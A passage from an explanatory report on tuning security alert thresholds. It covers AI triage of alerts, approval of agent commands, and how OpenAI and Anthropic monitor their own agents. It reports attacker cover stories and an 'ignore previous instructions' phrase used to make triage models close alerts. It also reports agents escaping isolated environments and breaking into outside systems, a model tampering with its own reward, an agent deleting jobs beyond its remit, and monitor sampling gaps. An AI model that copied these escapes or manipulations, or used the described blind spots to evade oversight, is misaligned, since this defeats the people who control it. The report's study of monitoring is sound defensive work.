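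But capture–recapture works poorly with two versions of the same detector. Google's retrained model found everything the fixed one did, so the formula would give a total of 53, with none missed by both. That isn't believable, because the two models shared an initial filter and much of their training data. A rescan is more informative if the new detector uses different evidence, such as a list of addresses investigators have since linked to attackers.

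Rescanning also depends on keeping the logs and applying the same definition of a threat throughout. Pinterest sometimes relabels samples from past days when its policies change, so that a change in definition isn't mistaken for a rise in violations.

### Incidents found by outsiders

An organisation learns of some misses only when a customer, the police or another organisation notices the damage. Four of the 11 known successful attacks at the Illinois supercomputing centre had no related alert, so 64% of the known attacks raised one. The share for all successful attacks is lower if some remain unknown.

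Incidents reported by outsiders are real, unlike planted ones, but they aren't a random sample, because outsiders notice stolen money or a broken website sooner than quiet spying. An outside report is most useful as a starting point for investigators, who can trace where the system lost track of the attack and then look for similar attacks.

### Reviewer time and the threshold

The table shows one possible plan for the team that can review 150 alerts a day. The amounts are illustrative.

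| Method | Effort | Share of reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 5 events a day | 3% |
| Checks just below the threshold | 10 events a day | 7% |
| Planted attacks | One a day | About 1%, more if analysts investigate fully |
| Channel comparison | Matching 45 incidents a year | Well under 1% |
| Rescanning | 300 extra alerts, twice a year | About 1% |
| Outside incidents | A day or more for each | Depends on the number |

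The 15 daily checks would replace the 15 lowest-ranked alerts that the team now reads. About one in 226 of those alerts is true, so the team would miss one more harmful event every 15 days, or about 24 a year. The checks would find only about four a year. They are worth doing for what they reveal about the detector, so a team with a long queue should do only a few, but do them regularly.

Checks of events just below the threshold give the most direct evidence of where to set it. Under the cost rule in the earlier example, the team should lower the threshold if more than one in 500 of these events are harmful and reviewers have time for the extra alerts. In the example only one in 1,001 is harmful, so the threshold should stay where it is, even though the team knows it is missing some threats. A year of checks would find about four harmful events at a rate of one in 1,001 and about seven at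 one in 500, so the team could distinguish the two rates only roughly.

Comparing channels can show that the detection rate is low, but not whether a different threshold would help. To learn that, the team has to trace individual misses found through planted attacks, rescans or outside reports.

| Where the system lost the threat | Likely response |
|---|---|
| No log recorded it | Collect the missing data |
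| It scored far below the threshold | Write a new rule or add a detector |
| It scored just below the threshold | Lower the threshold if similar events pass the cost rule |
| Nobody read the alert | Improve the ranking, add reviewers or raise the threshold |
| A reviewer dismissed the alert | Improve the evidence shown, or get second opinions |

Lowering the threshold is the right response to only one of these five. In the last two, it would probably make matters worse by adding false alerts. A single embarrassing incident is also a poor reason to lower the threshold, since the missed threat may have scored too low for any workable threshold to catch.

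## Can an AI do the first review?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an alert, look up related activity and decide whether a person needs to see it. In recent tests, models removed most of the false alerts but also closed many true ones, unless a fixed policy limited what they could close. People don't reliably catch these mistakes, because analysts who see that a model has judged an alert harmless tend to agree. But people also do badly on their own when they have to approve hundreds of routine requests, and in one large test a model caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

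### From alert to verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that follows the steps of a normal triage. The model starts with one alert and can search a monitoring system that holds four days of logs. It can look for other alerts on the same machine, follow an address or username through other records, and count how often something happened. It decides what to look up and when to stop. Then it either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst, and gives its reasons.

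With the London–Madrid login, for example, a model could make the same checks as a human reviewer, then close the alert and give the company's VPN as the reason.

Canale used a simpler arrangement in the simulated company described earlier. The model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and details of the people and devices involved. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the events it had relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. Each decision took between one and six seconds and cost less than a cent, compared with the $5 assumed earlier for a human review.

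### How a person's corrections reach the model

The quickest way to correct a model is to change its written instructions, for example by adding that a certain address range belongs to the company's VPN. The REFINE system, described earlier, writes such instructions from past verdicts. A system can also store past cases and look up similar ones when a new alert arrives. It can reuse the analyst's verdict, as L2DHF does, or show those cases to the model as examples. People can read and delete instructions and stored cases, but the effects of retraining are harder to inspect or undo because it changes the model itself.

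Canale's results show that retraining can make a model worse. Canale trained a small model on 1,208 labelled alerts, then tested it on types of attack that were missing from its training. The model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. A second pass through the same labelled alerts reduced this to 13%. Canale also trained the first-pass model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and earns points for good ones. This made the model worse in all six runs, and it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts.

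The scoring system may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a true one. It earned 0.5 for sending a true alert to a reviewer and nothing for sending a false one. Closing an alert that has probability p of being true earns 1 − 2p on average, and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Under the cost rule in the earlier example, a review is worthwhile if p is above 0.002, so the scoring rewarded the model for closing alerts that were far too likely to be real. Canale offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

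### True alerts that the models closed

Canale first let two of Google's models triage every alert from one detector. The detector caught 39 of the 73 attacks on the simulated company.

| Who decides what analysts see | Attacks that reach analysts | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini flash-lite, a small, cheap model | 22 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with stricter conditions for closing | 28 | 7.3 |
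| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks the detector had caught. The stricter conditions let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. This kept about a third of the attacks that flash-lite would otherwise have removed. Neither model cited an event it hadn't been shown, so invented evidence didn't cause these errors.

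An attacker can also influence the verdict, because they supply some of the alert's text. Crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Plausible cover stories worked better, such as a note saying that the site's engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair. Canale let a simulated attacker see each verdict and try again. Within eight attempts, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it had not already closed by itself. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, at 17% within four attempts.

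Tsegai and colleagues found even higher losses. They ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. They tried five ways of organising its work, from a few quick searches to repeated self-checking, and the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts in each. Newer models might well do better, but they could share weaknesses found in the investigation records.

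The most common problem was treating an empty search as evidence of safety. One version of the system dismissed 30% of the attack alerts when its searches found something and 99% when they found nothing. A search can come back empty because the model looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Most versions also found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though people may never look at a dismissed alert again.

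Asking the model to check its own work made it less accurate. One self-checking version corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which separate copies of the model do the checking. One copy proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18% of all alerts to analysts.

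That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A team that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false positives. Rules seldom separate attacks from harmless alerts this cleanly in real queues, but a tally of past verdicts for each rule is a sensible baseline for any AI reviewer. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA around mistakes they had found in the same set of alerts, so its miss rate could be higher on other alerts.

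### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's recommended system sorts alerts before they reach the model. Rare, severe alerts and those with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model can close the rest only when its confidence is at least 0.9.

In three simulated worlds, the detectors caught 127 attacks, 102 of which would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 closed alerts about some of the other 25 but left at least one open for each attack, so all 25 reached analysts too. It also cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new worlds, four attacks didn't reach analysts because it closed every alert about them.

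The earlier example shows why such a policy helps. Suppose a model closes 90% of the false alerts and a third of the true ones, roughly as in Canale's first test. The team can review 150 of the 1,018 alerts from the middle setting.

| How the team chooses its 150 reviews | Harmful events caught |
|---|---|
| At random, without a model | 2.7 |
| The model screens every alert | About 12 |
| Highest scores first, without a model | 14.2 |
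| The 114 highest scores go to reviewers, and the model screens the rest | About 15 |

These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the model is equally likely to lose a true alert at any score. Under these assumptions, having the model screen every alert is much better than picking alerts at random but worse than sorting the queue by score. The model becomes useful when it handles only the alerts that reviewers would probably never reach. A stricter threshold is also a strong alternative. In a simpler set of simulated worlds, one of Canale's detectors, without a model, caught 65% of attacks at one false positive a day.

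### When analysts see the model's verdict

Microsoft has tested AI assistance with working analysts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues) found that the Security Copilot assistant made people faster and more accurate at tasks such as summarising incidents and analysing scripts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) later tested a version that does the first review itself. It assesses emails that employees have reported as suspicious and closes those it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst.

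The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. One worked without the agent. The second saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the top of the list. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. Each analyst judged 25 real emails. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to see how people would respond to errors.

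Bono, who works for Microsoft, estimates that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes a perfect agent that closes every email it classifies as harmless, and 83% of the gain comes from not reviewing those emails. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and a queue in which 20% are malicious, the gain falls to about threefold.

The trial also measured over-reliance, which is accepting an automated verdict without enough checking.

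| What the agent said about the email | Analyst error | With the verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called it harmless | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| Correctly called it harmless | Reported it as malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly called it malicious | Agreed that it was malicious | 54% | 48% |

The analysts relied on the agent's "harmless" verdicts, so they made many fewer false reports but were far more likely to miss a threat. Its "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. Each analyst saw only one email that the agent had wrongly cleared, but the increase in misses was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Some of the increase may come from the order of the emails. The group with the agent saw five flagged emails first, and after that only one in 20 was malicious. As the experiments on rare targets showed, people can miss more threats simply because threats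 are rare.

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. This seems too strong, because analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still rejected it 54% of the time. If the agent flagged 80 of 100 malicious emails, analysts would catch about 70 by reviewing only the flagged emails and about 81 by reviewing everything. Catching the extra 11 would take roughly eight times as many reviews if 12% of the emails were malicious. Closing the cleared emails without review could still be the right choice for a busy team, but like any other threshold, it trades more missed threats for fewer wasted reviews.

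### How security teams use AI now

Analysts who can choose how to use a model seem to keep decisions for themselves. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the analysts mostly asked for help with interpreting technical data and polishing their writing. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that they used GPT-4 to understand commands and scripts, not as an authority on what to do. This is encouraging, but an assistant that responds only when asked leaves the analyst in charge of the alert, so Singh and colleagues' findings may not apply to a system that closes alerts before anyone sees them.

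Security operations centres are adopting AI faster than they are setting up ways to check it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 respondents by the security training company SANS Institute, found that 79% of operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* describes the remaining users as picking up AI case by case, with no shared rules for using or checking it. Teams without a defined workflow may still check their results, so the survey doesn't show exactly what share of teams never do.

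In a separate SANS survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier, according to WICPA's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (2026). Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. More people were using AI than a year earlier, so more would have had the chance to see it fail. The SANS Institute recommends that teams track precision and recall (the detection rate) instead of the number of AI tools they have deployed.

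### Approving an AI agent's commands

The largest comparison of human and AI reviewers comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve each command that could change something. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks these commands instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

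| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (14%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The 14% is no guide to how many attacks a security analyst would catch. Unlike an anomaly alert, an approval prompt appears even though no detector has found the command suspicious, and the person answering it is trying to finish another job. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Analysts do much better when judging threats is their main task. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, they dismissed only four of 23 real threats.

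The decline over a session probably carries over, at least to queues in which people approve one routine case after another. It fits the earlier experiments on rare targets and long watches. Users also reject 39% of the work plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual commands. They may pay more attention when a request is less frequent and concerns something they care about.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

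### What a second look removes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a two-stage classifier, a good example of automated triage, and reports results for each stage. The first stage quickly flags any command that might be dangerous. The second reasons about each flagged command before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 |
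|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage withdrew about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. That is a much better trade-off than in Canale's first test, but removing false alarms still meant losing some correct ones. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

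The second stage is still necessary in practice. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. A session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless commands at the first stage's false-positive rate, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of commands, which could contain an attacker's text. This design keeps out some of the cover stories that fooled the models in Canale's tests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

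Users can correct the classifier by editing its instructions. They can list trusted services, add actions it should block, and write exceptions for harmless ones. These exceptions can cause the same problems as exclusions in a detection rule, so they need the same kind of review.

### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job. Other people's jobs have almost identical names, and cancelling one of those counts as unauthorised. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%.

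Of the 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder. Auto mode allows these without sending them to the classifier, because programmers can normally review and undo them. But the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored data in such files, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it edited the list directly. The classifier allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review. It also blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

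The 17% and the 81% come from very different tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases were real actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out oversteps that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues put a permitted target beside a forbidden one in every case. The classifier often couldn't tell them apart because its input didn't include the list of who owned each job.

| Test of the classifier | Cases | Missed |
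|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real oversteps by the agent | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% |
| AmPermBench, including file edits | 142 | 81% |

Ji and colleagues say their figure shouldn't be read as the miss rate in everyday use. They ran each request once, with one version of the agent, and another model judged all the agent's actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. One of the four kinds of task produced 78 of the misses, but without it the miss rate would still be 64%. The classifier has also changed since the test in April, and Anthropic now gives it more information about the state of a project. The most useful lesson for alert triage is that a model can be good at spotting dangerous actions and poor at telling whether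 someone had permission. Benign triggers raise that problem because the suspicious activity is real and the reviewer has to find out whether the organisation allowed it.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them, compared with the roughly 16 they would have caught if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a tired person behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

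Models' mistakes overlap too. All five versions in Tsegai and colleagues' main test missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about nine. The overlap isn't surprising, since they all used the same model and the same logs. But at least one version caught each of the other 199 alerts, while the best single version caught 134. Disagreement between reviewers is therefore a good reason to escalate an alert.

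A model can also miss the same attacks as the detector, because an attack that is new to the detector may well be new to the model. The detection rules in Canale's recommended system were tuned on only some types of attack. The whole system caught 88% of attacks of those types and 17% of the rest. Most of that loss happens before the model reviews anything, but the retrained models were also worse on unfamiliar attacks.

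### Who checks the alerts the AI closes?

When a model closes an alert, the analyst can't correct the decision, and the system gets no verdict to learn from. A person therefore has to check a random sample of the closed alerts, as Sophos does with AACT. In the example where a model screens all 1,018 alerts, it closes about 906 a day, including six true ones. Checking 20 closed alerts a day would take less than two hours and find about four true alerts in a month. If the model wrongly closed only 2% of the true alerts, a month of checks would probably find none. The sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, but it would reveal a model that was wrongly closing a third of the true alerts.

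Reviewers shouldn't see the model's verdict while they check its work, since Bono's trial suggests they would miss more if they saw that it had called an alert harmless. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue would also help, because reviewers then couldn't guess which alerts the model had already closed. They can see the model's reasons after recording their own verdict, which also makes it easier to correct a bad instruction.

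Random checks find few rare attacks, so a team should also plant some and keep part of the set secret from whoever adjusts the model. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

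## How do AI developers tune alerts about their own models?

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models to read records of their own AI agents' actions, and they send the most worrying cases to human reviewers. Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted, though Claude Code's auto mode judges a command before it runs. Both companies have disclosed roughly how much they monitor and how many cases people see. Neither appears to have published how often its reviewers find a real problem or how their verdicts have changed the monitoring settings, so the most useful evidence comes from failures the companies have described.

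### From a transcript to a reviewer

An agent's transcript records its instructions, the commands it ran, the results, and often the reasoning it wrote out before acting, called its chain of thought. Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. A second model, the monitor, reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the case goes to a second check, which uses the context to drop cases where, for example, the employee had asked for the deletion. A person reviews the remaining cases. If an alert turns out to be false, staff can change the monitor's instructions, the threshold or the second check.

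Feedback poses a risk here that it doesn't with a database or a hospital monitor, because a model in training adapts to whatever earns rewards. If developers cut the reward whenever a monitor flags the model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI saw this effect in earlier research. When a training example triggers its monitors, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a classifier that monitors training. Developers can safely use verdicts to tune the monitor but have to be careful about using them to train the model.

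### OpenAI's first five months

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on its monitoring of internal coding agents. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the system had monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

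The monitor raised about 46 moderate alerts a week. If there were 50 million sessions, one in 50,000 triggered a moderate alert, but that rate doesn't show what share of real cases the monitor caught. The lack of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. A monitor that catches 90% of severe cases would miss two in a row only 1% of the time, while one that catches 10% would miss 28 in a row about 5% of the time.

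OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is weak evidence about how much the monitor misses, because employees report what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, 30 of them obvious and 70 subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 30 obvious cases and seven subtle ones will flag every session the employees reported, but it will catch only 37% of the misbehavior.

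The number of reports matters too. Even if employees had reported a random sample of cases, a monitor that caught ten out of ten would show only that its detection rate was probably above 74%. Catching 100 out of 100 would raise that threshold to 97%. The comparison can expose a bad monitor, since missing something an employee spotted would be a clear failure, but a perfect score is only weak evidence that the monitor is good.

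### Changes after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, Diario TI reports. The March figures came from coding sessions, so they did not cover the evaluations where the incident began.

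OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out an expanded system with four layers.

| Layer | What examines the agent's work | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers that read the model's internal activity | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1 | A model that reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases |
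| 2 | An investigating agent that can read the full history and run code | Cases that still look serious or worth studying |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation that also uses network logs | Cases that a person should see |

OpenAI set layer 0 to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026) reports that internal coding traffic and the training of the most advanced models go straight to layer 1.

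The random 5% serves the same purpose as the random checks Vishwakarma and colleagues used. If layer 1 finds three problems in that sample, layer 0 probably missed about 60. But a model judges the sample, so the estimate excludes any problems that both layers miss.

False alarms still limit what OpenAI can do with the results. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic can page them only during working hours, except for internal coding traffic, where OpenAI has turned paging off. This lets the company keep a sensitive monitor without disturbing people all night, but an alert from other traffic at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until staff start work at 9 am on Monday.

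When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, enough time to respond overnight but perhaps not over a weekend. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the agents if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Mistakenly dismissing an alert would then do more harm than responding slowly, because the agents would keep running.

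A real case in September is better evidence than the replay, which tested the monitors on an incident OpenAI already understood. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some of its training. This one success shows that the system can work but not how often it does, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account gives no detection rates.

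OpenAI says that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more test cases than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6. It attributes part of the advantage to staff having optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. A team that switches to a new monitor model should therefore retune the instructions before comparing it with the old one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. A model now also needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and from there to public release. Wider coverage closes the gap that the July incident exposed, but it doesn't make the monitors more accurate on traffic they already covered.

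### What Anthropic's sample can reveal

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives sampling rates for each kind of internal traffic. The rates in the table come from a security commentator's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last column shows the calculated number of records of a problem needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Records needed |
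|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The monitors in the first and third rows read only the model's output, while the others also read the prompt. The calculation assumes that the system picks each record independently. A long session leaves many records, so the monitor is more likely to read part of the session than any single action.

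A second stage then filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. A problem is caught only if it is sampled, flagged, passed on and recognised, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the problems it reads, the second stage keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the problems they see. Together they would catch 65% of problems if the monitor read all traffic, 16% if it read 25%, and 0.13% if it read 0.2%. These accuracy figures are invented, but better reviewers or a better threshold would hardly help at the lowest sampling rates.

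A small sample is still good for finding repeated behaviour. A monitor that checked 0.2% of ten million records would check 20,000. If one record in 1,000 showed some bad behaviour, the sample would contain about 20 examples, enough for staff to notice and study. But a catastrophic action that appeared in only one record would have a one in 500 chance of being sampled.

From the 50 weekly cases, researchers can learn what share of the final queue is real misbehaviour, which harmless activity keeps triggering the monitor, and whether a new kind of misbehaviour has appeared, but not what the second stage wrongly removed. If Anthropic sets that stage to produce about 50 cases, the number will stay the same even when misbehaviour doubles, as with any other alert budget.

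Some problems never enter the sample because the activity wasn't logged or monitored. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic kept no log of that employee's AI use, and its offline monitors didn't cover the agents involved. One agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record.

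Monitoring had a larger gap in evaluations. The same commentator says the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic is less specific, saying that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents and added a classifier to its evaluations that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. The August sampling rates are therefore partly out of date.

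### True warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also monitors the artificial environments in which its models attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. Some are flawed because they reward cheating or can't be solved without it. An automated review flags suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each one. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed these warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

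Anthropic hasn't said how many warnings reviewers dismissed or why. Overload is a plausible cause, because by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than people could fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them.

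With so many faults, reviewers have much less reason to expect a false alert than they would in a security queue. Suppose 10% of environments are faulty, and a detector flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Half of its alerts would be true, compared with about 0.02% at the base rate in the security example.

Wrongly dismissing a warning can also do lasting damage, because the model keeps learning from the faulty task. To see how much, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its isolated environment and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows why the warnings matter, but training on 80 bad environments at once is far more extreme than letting a few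 through, so it doesn't measure the harm from a single mistaken dismissal.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the people who build the environments to make the detector more precise. It needs both changes, because stricter criteria alone would keep more false alerts open and could recreate the backlog. Rechecking old dismissals before using them to tune the detector would also be sensible, because the detector could otherwise learn to ignore the same faults.

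### Flags that nobody recorded

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this blocking did not operate on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with the models there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flags.

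The setting worked like a very broad exclusion that also erased the evidence of what it suppressed. Reviewers received no flags from the platforms, just as they would have if every exchange had been harmless.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number | What staff read |
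|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This result is reassuring about the 62. Among the 378 deliberate tests, there could still be up to about 34 concerning transcripts even if a random sample of 30 contained none. Such tests are also benign triggers, so a reviewer has to know what the contractor was assigned to do. If staff read no transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless, the review can't show how many concerning ones Sonnet 5 missed.

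Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the missing record distorted its risk assessment. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards against known biological weapons and rated the risk as very low. The company has since raised its rating for that period to low, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

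A simple alert for an unexpected lack of flags might have caught the fault much earlier. The 1,197 transcripts average three or four a day. If the original classifiers would have flagged anything close to that number, a week without a flag from such busy platforms should have made somebody suspicious. Such an alert takes little effort to add, and any setting that turns off blocking can leave logging on.

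### The search through 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out that the earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) asks why anyone should trust the company's monitoring to detect serious misbehaviour when it missed unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs.

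The first search covered those 141,000 transcripts but missed others. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January, so the first search had found at most three-quarters of the incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

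The four severe incidents consisted of seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from one of them. One person reading 12 an hour would need nearly 400 years to read all the flagged transcripts. A very loose first stage makes sense when a model does the second review, because a false positive then mainly uses computing power.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of all severe incidents, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. The team also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. A search for internet access also can't rule out other serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage of internal research.

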